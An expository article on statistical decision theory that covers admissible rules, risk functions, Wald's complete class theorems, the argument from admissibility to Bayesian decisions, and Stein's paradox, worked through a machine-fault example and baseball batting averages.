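# Admissible decision rules and Wald's complete class theorems

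## Risk functions, dominance and admissible rules

A decision rule is a plan, fixed before any evidence comes in, for how to respond to each possible observation. A rule is *admissible* if no other available rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Abraham Wald (1902–1950), the mathematician who founded statistical decision theory, made this idea central to the subject. His complete class theorems show that, under stated conditions, admissible rules are Bayes rules, which minimise expected loss under some probability distribution over the states. Defenders of Bayesian decision-making have based an argument on these theorems, but critics dispute how much it proves.

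### Wald's general problem

When Wald took up statistics in the late 1930s, estimation and hypothesis testing had separate theories. In a 1939 paper, he treated both as the problem of choosing a decision rule when some mistakes are worse than others. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), regard this paper as arguably the first on statistical decision theory. According to Schneeweiss, in *Abraham Wald* (2005), it already contained nearly all the main concepts of the later theory, though not always under their present names.

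Some problems fit neither the theory of estimation nor the theory of hypothesis testing. Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, describes a manufacturer who has to keep a product's quality between two limits and wants to learn from a sample whether it is below, within or above that range. The manufacturer could estimate the quality and report the band the estimate falls in, but Wald denied that this would be the best answer. He instead listed the possible decisions, assigned a loss to each possible error, and looked for a good rule. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, points out that estimation and testing then differ only in the set of available actions, since an estimator picks a value and a test picks one hypothesis from a list.

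### From losses to risks

Suppose an operator must either run a machine or stop it, without knowing whether it is sound or faulty. The machine's condition is the *state* (or parameter), θ, and running and stopping are the *actions*, a. The *loss* L(θ, a) measures how bad it is to take action a when the state is θ. Here the loss is 2 for stopping a sound machine, 10 for running a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. Wald held that such numbers cannot be derived from mathematics or statistics because they depend on the purpose of the inquiry, though in industrial production they can often be measured in money.

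The operator's evidence is an alarm that goes off with probability 0.1 if the machine is sound and 0.8 if it is faulty. The *observation*, x, is either alarm or silence. The probability of an observation given a state, P(x | θ), is the *likelihood*. A *decision rule* δ assigns an action δ(x) to each observation. With two observations and two actions, there are four such rules.

The *risk function* R(θ, δ) is the average loss of rule δ in state θ, taken over the observations that the state could produce:

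R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x))

Under the rule "stop only on an alarm", the risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 if the machine is sound, because the alarm goes off one time in ten and the operator stops unnecessarily. If the machine is faulty, the risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2, because the alarm fails to go off two times in ten and the operator runs the machine. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Rule | Risk if sound | Risk if faulty |
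|---|---|---|
| Always run | 0 | 10 |
| Always stop | 2 | 0 |
| Stop only on an alarm | 0.2 | 2 |
| Stop only on silence | 1.8 | 8 |

A rule's risk function is its whole row, one number per state, and it evaluates the rule before the operator has heard anything. Each number is a mean loss, and one could question the choice to use means. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to look only at mean loss, since the full distribution of losses contains more information. They also show that comparing whole distributions leaves exactly the same rules admissible as comparing means when the actions yield at most two different losses in each state, as they do for the machine.

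### Dominance and what it leaves open

A rule δ *dominates* another rule δ′ if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, that is, if R(θ, δ) ≤ R(θ, δ′) for every θ, with strict inequality for some θ. A rule is admissible if no available rule dominates it, and inadmissible otherwise.

In the table, stopping only on an alarm dominates stopping only on silence, because its risk is lower whether the machine is sound (0.2 against 1.8) or faulty (2 against 8). No other rule is dominated. Always running has the lowest risk when the machine is sound, and always stopping has the lowest when it is faulty. Stopping only on an alarm has lower risk than always running when the machine is faulty, and lower risk than always stopping when it is sound. So three of the four rules are admissible.

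Whether a rule is admissible depends on which rules are available, and the theory usually allows *randomised rules*, which choose among actions with fixed probabilities. In each state, the risk of a randomised rule is the average of the risks of the rules it mixes, with those probabilities as weights. Suppose the operator could not use the rule of stopping only on an alarm. Neither always running nor always stopping dominates stopping only on silence, but ignoring the alarm and tossing a fair coin to choose between them does. Writing the risk for a sound machine first, the coin toss has risks (1, 5), which are lower in both states than the risks (1.8, 8) of stopping only on silence.

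All three admissible rules remain admissible when randomised rules are allowed. Always running the machine is the only rule with zero risk when it is sound, and always stopping it is the only rule with zero risk when it is faulty, so neither can be dominated. Stopping only on an alarm has a risk of 0.2 on a sound machine and 2 on a faulty one, whereas a mixture of always running and always stopping with the same risk on a sound machine has a risk of 9 on a faulty one. Adding the rule of stopping only on silence to the mixture does not help, because that rule has a higher risk than stopping only on an alarm in both states.

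Dominance is therefore only a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of rules but not others. It eliminates one row of the table and does not rank the remaining three. Rougier also warns against inferring that every admissible rule is better than every inadmissible one. Stopping only on silence is inadmissible and always running is admissible, but an operator who switched from the first to the second would raise the risk on a faulty machine from 8 to 10. A rule's inadmissibility is a reason to look for a rule that dominates it, not to switch to just any admissible rule.

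Wald made admissibility his first principle for choosing a decision rule and wrote that there could "scarcely be given any argument" against it, but he immediately added that many admissible rules generally remain. Eight decades later, Manski and Tetenov describe much the same situation, in which discarding inadmissible rules is uncontroversial but there is no consensus on how to choose among the rest.

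### Two ways to choose among admissible rules

A *minimax rule* minimises the maximum risk over all states, max_θ R(θ, δ). Of the four rules in the table, always stopping and stopping only on an alarm share the lowest worst-case risk, 2. A mixture of the two does better. If the operator always stops on an alarm and stops with probability 9/19 on silence, the risk is 20/19, about 1.05, whether the machine is sound or faulty. Wald had shown that under certain conditions the minimax rule has the same risk in every state. He valued this property, which lets the statistician quote the risk of a decision without knowing the state.

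The other approach begins with a *prior* π, a probability distribution over the states that the operator fixes before the observation. The average risk of a rule under the prior is

r(π, δ) = Σ_θ π(θ) R(θ, δ)

and a *Bayes rule* for π is a rule that makes this average as small as possible. (Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, is a different thing.) Let q be the prior probability that the machine is faulty. The average risk is 10q for always running, 2(1 − q) for always stopping, and 0.2 + 1.8q for stopping only on an alarm. Always running is best when q is below 1/41, or about 2.4 per cent. Always stopping is best when q is above 9/19, or about 47 per cent. In between, the operator should stop only on an alarm. Each of the three admissible rules is thus the right choice for some range of priors, while stopping only on silence is best for none.

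Both approaches respect dominance, except possibly when rules tie. If a criterion of either kind selects a single rule, that rule is admissible, because any rule that dominated it would score at least as well and would also be selected. Manski and Tetenov note that when several rules tie, some may be inadmissible, because states that do not affect the maximum do not count in a minimax comparison, and states with zero prior weight do not count in a Bayes comparison.

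The prior q = 9/19 can also be used to prove that no rule has a highest risk below 20/19. Under that prior, always stopping and stopping only on an alarm both have an average risk of 20/19, and the other two rules average about 4.7. No rule, randomised or not, therefore averages less than 20/19, and a rule's highest risk is never below its average. Hult proves the general result in *Decision theory*: a Bayes rule is minimax if its risk in every state is at most its average risk under the prior.

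Wald leaned towards minimax. He thought it "very reasonable" to minimise average risk if one could express prior confidence in the states as a probability distribution, but he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct such a distribution. In the machine example, minimax ignores how common faults are, which can raise the average risk. If one machine in a thousand is faulty, always running has an average risk of 0.01, compared with 1.05 for the minimax rule, because the operator keeps stopping silent machines that are almost certainly sound. The statistician Leonard Savage found minimax too conservative and in 1951 proposed minimising the maximum *regret* instead, which is the risk minus the smallest loss possible in that state. For the machine, regret equals risk because the smallest possible loss is 0 in both states, so Savage's proposal gives the same rule.

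### Complete classes

A set of rules is a *complete class* if every rule outside it is dominated by some rule inside it. It is *essentially complete* if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside is at least as good, meaning that its risk is no higher in any state. A statistician who judges rules by their risk can therefore limit the search to either kind of set without missing a better rule.

Complete and essentially complete classes differ in how they treat rules with the same risks. For example, the machine might have a lamp that lights at random half the time, whatever the state. One operator stops the machine on every alarm and also on silence when the lamp is lit; another stops it on every alarm and also on silence when the lamp is dark. Both rules have risks (1.1, 1) and both are admissible, so neither dominates the other. A complete class must therefore contain both, while an essentially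 complete class needs only one.

The set of all rules is trivially complete, so the interesting question is how small a complete class can be. A *minimal complete class* is a complete class that has no complete proper subset. Erich Lehmann introduced the notion in 1947, and Bickel and Doksum (2022), in *Erich L. Lehmann*, describe it as a pillar of the theory that Wald later developed. If a minimal complete class exists, it consists of exactly the admissible rules. Hult gives the full proof, which has two halves.

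Every admissible rule belongs to every complete class. If an admissible rule lay outside a complete class, some member of the class would dominate it, but by definition no rule dominates an admissible rule.

Conversely, a minimal complete class C contains no inadmissible rule. Suppose C contained an inadmissible rule δ, and let δ₁ be a rule that dominates δ. Either δ₁ is in C, or some member of C dominates δ₁ and therefore δ. In both cases, C has a member δ₂ that dominates δ. Since δ₂ also dominates every rule that δ dominates, C remains complete without δ, which contradicts its minimality.

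For problems with two states and two actions, in which each action is right in one state and wrong in the other, Hult also derives the form of the minimal complete class. The result is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the basic theorem of hypothesis testing. Each rule in the class sets a threshold for the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation in one state divided by its probability in the other. In the machine example, an alarm is 0.8/0.1 = 8 times as probable if the machine is faulty as if it is sound, and silence is 0.2/0.9 = 2/9 times as probable. The operator stops the machine when the ratio is above the threshold, runs it when the ratio is below, and may randomise when the two are equal. A threshold above 8 means always running, one below 2/9 means always stopping, and one in between means stopping only on an alarm. A threshold of exactly 8 or 2/9 also allows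 mixtures of the neighbouring rules, including the minimax rule. No threshold yields the rule of stopping only on silence, because any threshold low enough to stop the machine on silence also stops it on an alarm.

The qualification "where one exists" is necessary. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, give a problem with a single state and no informative observation, in which one chooses a number greater than 0 and at most 1 and loses that amount. Choosing c/2 instead of c halves the loss, so every rule is inadmissible. Complete classes still exist; the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on form one, because every other choice is larger than some number in the list. But any complete class in this problem stays complete when one member is removed, so none is minimal. This happens because the ideal choice, 0, is not allowed, although choices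 arbitrarily close to it are.

Problems that look more like ordinary statistics can have the same defect. Hult considers an observation that follows a normal distribution centred on an unknown θ, with a loss of 1 if the estimate falls below θ and 0 otherwise. A higher estimate is always safer, so adding 1 to any estimator produces another that dominates it, and no admissible rule exists. Hult uses the example to show that a Bayes rule may also fail to exist. According to Manski and Tetenov, applications of Wald's theory typically have enough regularity to exclude such cases, so that every inadmissible rule is dominated by an admissible one. The admissible rules then form the minimal complete class.

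## The argument from admissibility to Bayesian decisions

In the machine example, each of the three admissible rules is a Bayes rule for some range of priors, and the inadmissible rule is a Bayes rule for none. The complete class theorem for finite problems shows that this pattern does not depend on the example's numbers. Supporters of Bayesian decision-making start from the theorem because it links a weak requirement, avoiding dominated rules, to a strong conclusion about how to decide.

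### The finite theorem

Suppose that there are finitely many states, observations and actions, and that randomised rules are available. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, treated this case. Two statements hold:

- Every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior.
- Every Bayes rule for a prior with full support, meaning one that gives every state positive probability, is admissible.

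The full-support condition matters because a Bayes rule can be inadmissible if its prior gives some state zero probability. Suppose the operator could also scrap the machine, at a loss of 5 if it is sound and 0 if it is faulty. If the operator is certain of a fault, always scrapping has an average risk of 0, so it is a Bayes rule. But always stopping also has zero risk on a faulty machine, and its risk on a sound one is 2 instead of 5, so it dominates always scrapping. The two rules have the same average risk only because the prior gives no weight to a sound machine, the one state where their risks differ.

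The same problem arises in welfare economics, with people in place of states and utilities in place of losses. The counterpart of an admissible rule is a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that no alternative makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Characterizing Pareto Optima*, Che, Kim and colleagues (2020) consider a planner who gives all the weight to one person. The planner then ranks all the outcomes that are best for that person equally, including some that leave another person worse off without benefiting anyone.

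If a prior π has full support, any Bayes rule δ for π is admissible. Suppose some rule δ′ dominated δ. Then R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) in every state, with strict inequality in some state θ\*. If we multiply each inequality by π(θ) and add them up, we get r(π, δ′) < r(π, δ), which is strict because π(θ\*) is positive. This contradicts the fact that δ, as a Bayes rule for π, minimizes average risk under π.

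### From an admissible rule to a prior

The proof that every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior is geometric. *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) gives a version that also covers some problems with infinitely many states. The finite case goes as follows.

1. *Plot the rules.* If there are k states, the risk function of a rule is a list of k numbers, which fixes a point in k-dimensional space. The points of all available rules make up the *risk set* S. Let r be the point of the admissible rule δ.

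2. *Use randomisation.* Take any two rules and choose between them with probabilities t and 1 − t. Because the risk of a mixture is a weighted average, the mixture's point lies on the straight line between theirs. As t runs from 0 to 1, the point covers the whole line. S is therefore *convex*: it contains the line between any two of its points.

3. *Mark out the points that would dominate δ.* These are the points y other than r with yᵢ ≤ rᵢ in every state i. Call this region Q. It is also convex, and because δ is admissible, Q and S have no point in common.

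4. *Separate the two sets.* The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) between two convex sets that do not overlap. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, not all zero, and a number c such that Σ wᵢsᵢ ≥ c for every s in S and Σ wᵢyᵢ ≤ c for every y in Q.

5. *Show that no weight is negative.* Q extends downwards without limit in every coordinate. If some wᵢ were negative, one could make Σ wᵢyᵢ as large as one liked by moving far enough down in coordinate i, and it would exceed c.

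6. *Read off the prior.* Points of Q lie as close to r as one likes, so Σ wᵢrᵢ ≤ c. Since r also belongs to S, Σ wᵢrᵢ ≥ c. The sum for r is therefore exactly c, and no point of S has a smaller one. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. Under that prior, no rule has a lower average risk than δ.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) illustrates this with three actions whose gains in two possible worlds are (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the other actions dominates (2, 2), since each yields only 1 in one of the worlds. Yet no prior makes (2, 2) the best choice. If the first world has probability p, the other actions have expected gains of 10 − 9p and 1 + 9p, and the larger of these is never below 5.5. So without randomisation, an action can be admissible but not Bayes for any prior. If randomisation is allowed,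 an even mix of (1, 10) and (10, 1) has an expected gain of 5.5 in each world, so (2, 2) is dominated and no longer admissible.

### The prior behind a rule for the machine

For the machine, one can draw the construction with the risk on a sound machine on the horizontal axis and the risk on a faulty one on the vertical axis. The four rules without randomisation are the corners of a parallelogram, and the risk set is the parallelogram with its interior. "Stop only on an alarm" is the corner at (0.2, 2). An edge with slope −40 connects it to always running, at (0, 10), and an edge with slope −10/9 connects it to always stopping, at (2, 0).

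If a fault has prior probability q, points with equal average risk lie on a line (1 − q)x + qy = constant, whose slope is −(1 − q)/q. Such a line through the corner (0.2, 2) keeps the whole parallelogram on one side when its slope lies between those of the two edges, which means (1 − q)/q is between 10/9 and 40. So the rule at that corner is Bayes for every q from 1/41 to 9/19, the same range found earlier by comparing average risks directly. The proof guarantees only one prior, but a corner can have many. The minimax rule lies partway along the lower edge, where only one such line exists, so it is Bayes only for q = 9/19.

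A calculation that starts from the evidence confirms the range. The average risk of a rule is

r(π, δ) = Σₓ Σ_θ π(θ) P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x))

which has a separate part for each observation x. To minimise the total, the operator can minimise each part on its own. For a given x, the products π(θ) P(x | θ) are proportional to the *posterior* probabilities, which are the probabilities of the states that Bayes' theorem yields once x is known. A Bayes rule thus takes, after each observation, an action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior.

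If the posterior probability of a fault is p, the expected loss is 10p from running the machine and 2(1 − p) from stopping it. Stopping is better when p is above 1/6, that is, when the odds of a fault are above 1 to 5. An alarm multiplies the prior odds by 8, so stopping after an alarm is right if the prior odds are at least 1 to 40, which means q is at least 1/41. Silence multiplies the prior odds by 2/9, so running the machine after silence is right if the prior odds are at most 9 to 10, which means q is at most 9/19.

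### When a full-support prior exists

Step 5 of the proof shows that the weights are nonnegative, but some may be zero. Demski originally stated that the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for full-support priors, and a reader replied with a counterexample. A forecaster announces a probability p that a coin will land heads and loses (1 − p)² if it lands heads and p² if it lands tails. Forecasting 0 is admissible, because every other forecast has a positive loss on tails. But if heads has prior probability q, the average loss q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest at p = q. Forecasting 0 is therefore Bayes only for the prior q = 0, which does not have full support.

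Demski conceded that the separation theorem gives only "≤" where the proof had assumed "<". The revised theorem equates admissible rules with Bayes rules for *some* prior, but a Bayes rule for some prior can be inadmissible, as always scrapping the machine shows. Because the forecaster chooses from a continuous range, Demski suspected that the original claim still held for finitely many actions, but did not know how to prove it.

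The suspicion was correct, and it can be proved with a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statisticians Edward Barankin and David Blackwell published in 1953. The theorem concerns convex sets that are compact, meaning closed and bounded. As Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina (2024) state it in *ABB theorems*, one can approximate every undominated point of such a set by points that are optimal for strictly positive weights. The forecast of 0, for example, is the limit of the forecasts 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, each of which is Bayes for a prior that gives heads that same probability.

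With finitely many actions and observations, there are finitely many rules without randomisation, so the risk set is a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. Che and colleagues point out that the approximation in the 1953 theorem is then exact. The points that are optimal for a given set of positive weights form a face of the polytope. A polytope has finitely many faces, and each includes its boundary. If a sequence of such points approaches r, infinitely many of them lie on one of these faces, which must therefore contain r. So r is itself optimal for positive weights. In a finite problem, therefore, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some full-support prior.

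The same equivalence appears in game theory, where the opponents' strategies take the place of the states. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, start from it and call it standard. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, prove it by showing that if an action is not optimal for any full-support belief, some mixture of the other actions dominates it. They note that game theorists have interpreted full support as caution, because the player rules out none of the opponents' strategies.

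For problems like the forecaster's, Che and colleagues give an exact condition that holds for any closed convex set. In terms of risks, a rule is admissible if and only if it survives some series of rounds. Each round has a prior and keeps only the rules that are Bayes for it among those still left, and the last round's prior has full support. Forecasting 0 survives because a first round with a prior that puts probability 1 on tails eliminates every other forecast. Always scrapping the machine survives a first round with a prior that puts probability 1 on a fault, but then loses to always stopping.

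### The argument and its supporters

The argument for Bayesian decision-making in finite problems has four premises:

1. The decision-maker can assign a loss to each action in each state, and should judge a rule by its risk function.
2. Randomised rules are available.
3. It is irrational to choose a rule that another available rule dominates.
4. In a finite problem, the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for full-support priors.

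It follows that a rational decision-maker chooses a rule that minimises expected loss under some full-support prior, and so acts after each observation as if updating that prior by Bayes' theorem. The fourth premise is a theorem. The conclusion is striking because none of the other premises refers to the probability of a state. Even statisticians who refuse to assign a probability to a fault in the machine want to avoid dominated rules, so by this argument they will act as if they had assigned one.

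In the 1972 preface to *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage credited the school of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who based probability on long-run frequency, with the important insight that the choice of a statistical procedure is subjective within the objective constraint of admissibility. He wrote that careful study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities, which express an individual's opinion, though he added that he did not mean this with mathematical finality. He therefore saw Bayesian statistics as a late development of Neyman and Pearson's ideas.

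Savage made the reasoning easier to see in an address to mathematicians, *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics* (1958), where he observed that users of statistics had always had to choose subjectively among operating characteristic curves. These curves give a test's probability of each decision in each state, much as a risk function gives its average loss. If that choice is unavoidable, the theorem shows how it relates to prior probabilities. An operator who stops the machine only on an alarm is acting as if the probability of a fault were between 2.4 and 47 per cent, and can ask whether that is believable.

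Demski prefers the complete class argument to its best-known rival, the Dutch book argument, for a different reason. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and the Dutch book argument shows that people whose betting odds break the laws of probability would accept one. Demski objects that believing something is not the same as being willing to bet on it, and that the bets are hypothetical, so it is unclear why a possible loss on them should constrain a real decision. The complete class argument compares rules for the problem that the decision-maker actually faces, and it identifies a better alternative to a bad choice instead of showing how a bookmaker could exploit it.

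This is an advantage, but "better" refers to risk, which is loss averaged over observations. Stopping only on an alarm dominates stopping only on silence, yet when a faulty machine gives no alarm, the dominated rule avoids a loss of 10 that the better rule incurs. The argument therefore applies only to a decision-maker who cares about average loss.

### How Wald regarded priors

Wald proved the theorems but did not draw this conclusion. In 1942 he doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct a prior, and in his later work priors appear as mathematical tools. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, proved theorems about two-person games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then used them to show that minimax statistical rules exist under weak conditions. In the statistical game, the statistician picks a rule and an imaginary opponent picks the state, so a prior is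 a randomised strategy for the opponent. In the machine example, the opponent's best strategy is the prior q = 9/19 from the earlier minimax proof. That proof does not require anyone to believe that 47 per cent of machines are faulty.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz used priors in the same way to study the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps taking observations until the likelihood ratio between two hypotheses crosses an upper or lower limit. Among tests with error probabilities no higher than its own, it needs the fewest observations on average under either hypothesis. This optimality result does not involve a prior, but Wald and Wolfowitz (1950) explain in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* that their proof of it had relied on a property of Bayes rules, the convexity of certain sets of priors.

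According to Savage, statisticians in the second quarter of the century, when such work took place, held that only special uncertainties, such as those of gambling apparatus, had probabilities, and they looked for other ways to handle the rest. He judged that this search had not come close to success and never could. By 1972 he listed minimax rules, which Wald had favoured, among the frequentist schools' ill-founded devices. Savage and Wald disagreed about what a prior is, and the theorem does not settle the disagreement because it guarantees only that a suitable prior exists.

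### Numerical losses and coin tosses

The proof assumes numerical losses and uses probabilities for randomising, so anyone who hoped to derive probability and expected utility from something more basic could complain that it already assumes both. The complaint applies most clearly to the second step, where the risk of a mixture is the average of the risks mixed. Someone who did not value a coin toss at its average would not agree that tossing a coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1) is worth (5.5, 5.5), and would have no reason to give up (2, 2) for it.

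Demski replies that the decision-maker can start with only a ranking of prospects in each state. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then yields numerical utilities, provided that the rankings of gambles satisfy certain axioms. One of these, independence, requires that if A is better than B, replacing A with B in a gamble makes the gamble worse when all else stays the same. To avoid assuming independence, Demski treats the coin flips as part of the world. Each state divides into versions in which the coin lands differently, and a randomised rule becomes an ordinary rule that responds to the coin. Violations of independence then supposedly become violations of admissibility. For the remaining step, Demski uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato on preferences that can be represented as sums, but this means allowing some utilities to be infinite.

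This is only a sketch, and according to the essay a detailed version is still in preparation. The details matter, as Demski's own payoffs show. Suppose the decision-maker takes (10, 1) on heads and (1, 10) on tails. With the coin inside the world there are four states. In the first world this policy pays 10 on heads and 1 on tails, and in the second it pays 1 on heads and 10 on tails. The action worth (2, 2) pays 2 in all four states. Neither option dominates the other, so admissibility over the four states cannot eliminate (2, 2). Eliminating it requires trading a gain on one side of the coin against a loss on the other within each world, which amounts to giving weights to the two sides. Pivato's theorem might supply such weights, but only from further assumptions about preference. The objection therefore still applies to any claim to derive probability from dominance alone. It is much weaker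 against people who already accept numerical losses and probabilities for coins, and who hesitate only over probabilities for states such as a fault in the machine.

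## Stein's paradox and what each side concludes from it

The finite theorem connects admissible rules with full-support priors, but in most ordinary estimation problems the unknown state can take infinitely many values. In one of the simplest such problems, the estimator that statisticians had used for more than a century turned out to be inadmissible. Frequentists and Bayesians both accept the proof but explain the result differently.

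### The usual estimator and its rival

Suppose a statistician takes one measurement of each of p unknown means, ξ₁, …, ξₚ. The measurements X₁, …, Xₚ are independent, and each Xᵢ follows a normal distribution with mean ξᵢ and variance 1. The state is the list of means, ξ, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors of the p estimates. The usual estimator uses Xᵢ as the estimate of ξᵢ. Each squared error has an expected value of 1, so the risk is p in every state.

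Charles Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that the usual estimator of a p-dimensional normal mean is admissible if p is 1 or 2 and inadmissible if p is 3 or more. He had been convinced that it was always admissible, and he credited conversations with the statisticians John Tukey and Herbert Robbins with helping to change his mind.

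One reason to doubt the usual estimator, X, is that it tends to lie too far from the origin. Its squared distance from the origin, ‖X‖² = X₁² + … + Xₚ², averages ‖ξ‖² + p, because measurement error adds 1 to the average of each square. If p is large, X is almost certainly farther from the origin than ξ is, so it seems sensible to pull the estimate back. The origin can be any point the statistician fixes before seeing the data.

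James and Stein gave an explicit formula for how far to pull:

δ(X) = (1 − (p − 2)/‖X‖²) X

With ten measurements and ‖X‖² = 20, for example, the estimator multiplies every measurement by 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

### Calculating the risk

James and Stein found the risk of their estimator by a long calculation with Poisson probabilities. Efron (2010), in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, gives a shorter proof that uses integration by parts. It rests on a formula now called Stein's identity, which holds for any sufficiently smooth function g:

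E[(Xᵢ − ξᵢ) g(X)] = E[∂g/∂Xᵢ]

The derivative of the normal density at Xᵢ is −(Xᵢ − ξᵢ) times the density, and integration by parts moves the derivative from the density to g.

Now take any estimator of the form (1 − b/‖X‖²)X. Its error is (X − ξ) − bX/‖X‖². Squaring this and averaging gives the risk

p − 2b E[Σᵢ (Xᵢ − ξᵢ)Xᵢ/‖X‖²] + b² E[1/‖X‖²]

To simplify the middle term, apply the identity with g = Xᵢ/‖X‖², whose derivative is 1/‖X‖² − 2Xᵢ²/‖X‖⁴. Over all p coordinates, these derivatives add up to (p − 2)/‖X‖². The risk is therefore

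p − [2b(p − 2) − b²] E[1/‖X‖²]

If p is at least 3, every b between 0 and 2(p − 2) brings the risk below p, whatever the means are. The saving is greatest at b = p − 2, which is James and Stein's choice and gives

R(ξ, δ) = p − (p − 2)² E[1/‖X‖²]

If all the means are 0, E[1/‖X‖²] is 1/(p − 2), so the risk is 2 however many means there are. For ten means, the risk rises from 2 at ξ = 0 to about 6.2 at ‖ξ‖² = 10, and it approaches 10 as ξ moves further from 0. The usual estimator has a risk of 10 for every ξ.

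### Why three dimensions are needed

The number p − 2 has a geometric explanation. The James–Stein estimator corrects X by an arrow of length (p − 2)/‖X‖ that points back to the origin. Measurement error can push X along the line from the origin or in any of the p − 1 directions at right angles to it. When error pushes X sideways, the arrow tilts to oppose the push, and each sideways direction contributes +1/‖X‖² to the sum in the middle term. When error pushes X outwards, the arrow gets shorter when it should get longer, which contributes −1/‖X‖². The sum is therefore (p − 2)/‖X‖², which is zero in two dimensions and positive in three or more.

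This explains why the James–Stein formula fails in two dimensions, but it doesn't rule out other formulas. Stein did that with a separate proof, based on a lower bound for the risk of any estimator. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that Lawrence Brown found in 1971 that the change at three dimensions is related to another in the theory of random motion. A particle in Brownian motion is certain to return arbitrarily close to its starting point in one or two dimensions, but in three or more it may drift away for good.

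### A gain in total error

The result seems paradoxical because the measurements are independent, so it is hard to see how measuring one mean could improve the estimate of another. The theorem does not guarantee a better estimate of any particular mean. Stein remarked that other unknown means cannot make it easier to estimate ξ₁ alone. If those means are held fixed, their measurements give no more information about ξ₁ than a coin toss, and randomising cannot produce an estimator that dominates X₁. The James–Stein estimator lowers the total error in every state, but in some states it raises the error of individual estimates.

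Efron simulated this with ten means, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth equal to 4. Over 1,000 trials, the total squared error averaged 8.13 for the James–Stein estimator and 10.12 for the usual one. Shrinking improved the estimates of the first nine means, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

Stein had worked out how large the error in a single component could get. By his approximation, if one of 100 means is 10 and the rest are 0, shrinking halves every measurement. The estimate of the large mean then has a squared error of about 25, compared with 1 for the usual estimator. The other 99 errors add up to about 25, so the total is about 50, half that of the usual estimator. Stein wrote that concentrating so much error in one component might be intolerable for some purposes, and he recommended splitting very large problems into smaller groups before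 shrinking.

The result therefore depends on a loss function that lets a smaller error on one mean make up for a larger error on another. Stein noted that there may be little or no improvement if the loss is the largest single error instead of the sum of squared errors. Some of his colleagues suspected that the result depended instead on squared error growing without limit. James and Stein answered them by proving that shrinkage still helps under a wide class of losses that flatten out as the total squared error t increases, including t/(1 + t), which never exceeds 1. They also stated a version of the theorem for measurements that are not normally distributed.

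### Batting averages

A guaranteed gain could still be too small to matter. Tukey said in 1972 that improvements in practice would not exceed 10 per cent. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested this on baseball data. They used 45 early at-bats from each of 18 players to predict their batting averages (hits per at-bat) for the rest of the 1970 season. After transforming the averages to give each a variance of about 1, they shrank them towards their common mean. (Estimating that mean from the data changes p − 2 to p − 3 in the formula.) The total squared error was 17.56 for the unshrunken averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones.

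In a popular 1977 article, Efron and Morris reported errors on the ordinary scale of batting averages of .077 without shrinking and .022 with it. Kurz (2019), in *Stein's Paradox and What Partial Pooling Can Do For You*, recomputed them as .0755 and .0214. On either scale, shrinking divides the error by about 3.5. It brought the prediction closer for 15 players in the first analysis and 16 in the second. The additional player was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter whom they had included as a hard case. He started at .400 and hit .346 afterwards. The first analysis shrank his average to .290, which is slightly further from .346 than .400 is, and the second shrank it to .294, which is slightly nearer.

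Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far the estimator could move any player's average. One version predicted .351 for Clemente and still had about a third of the error of the unshrunken averages.

Eighteen players in one season are a small test, and professional hitters are similar enough to suit shrinkage. Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict the remainder, starting from 567 players with at least 11 at-bats. The estimated squared error of a version of the James–Stein estimator was 0.525 times that of the unshrunken averages. Predicting the overall mean for everyone gave a ratio of 0.852, so even ignoring each player's own record was better than relying on it alone.

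The choice of group also matters in Brown's data. Pitchers, whose main job is not hitting, averaged .153 in those three months, against .255 for everyone else. Among pitchers alone, predicting the group's mean for every pitcher scored 0.127, compared with 0.164 for the James–Stein estimator. In this more uniform group, the individual records added little.

### The flat prior

The usual estimator is a *generalised Bayes rule*, though no ordinary prior yields it. Such a rule applies Bayes' theorem to weights over the states whose total may be infinite. Here the weights are the simplest ones, the *flat prior*, which gives equal weight to equal volumes of the space of possible ξ. Multiplying them by the likelihood yields a proper normal posterior centred on X, with variance 1 in each coordinate. For squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean, which is the usual estimator X for every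 p.

The proof that full-support Bayes rules are admissible in finite problems relies on comparing average risks, and that comparison fails under the flat prior. The usual estimator and the James–Stein estimator both have infinite average risk, so neither average is lower, even though the James–Stein estimator dominates the usual one.

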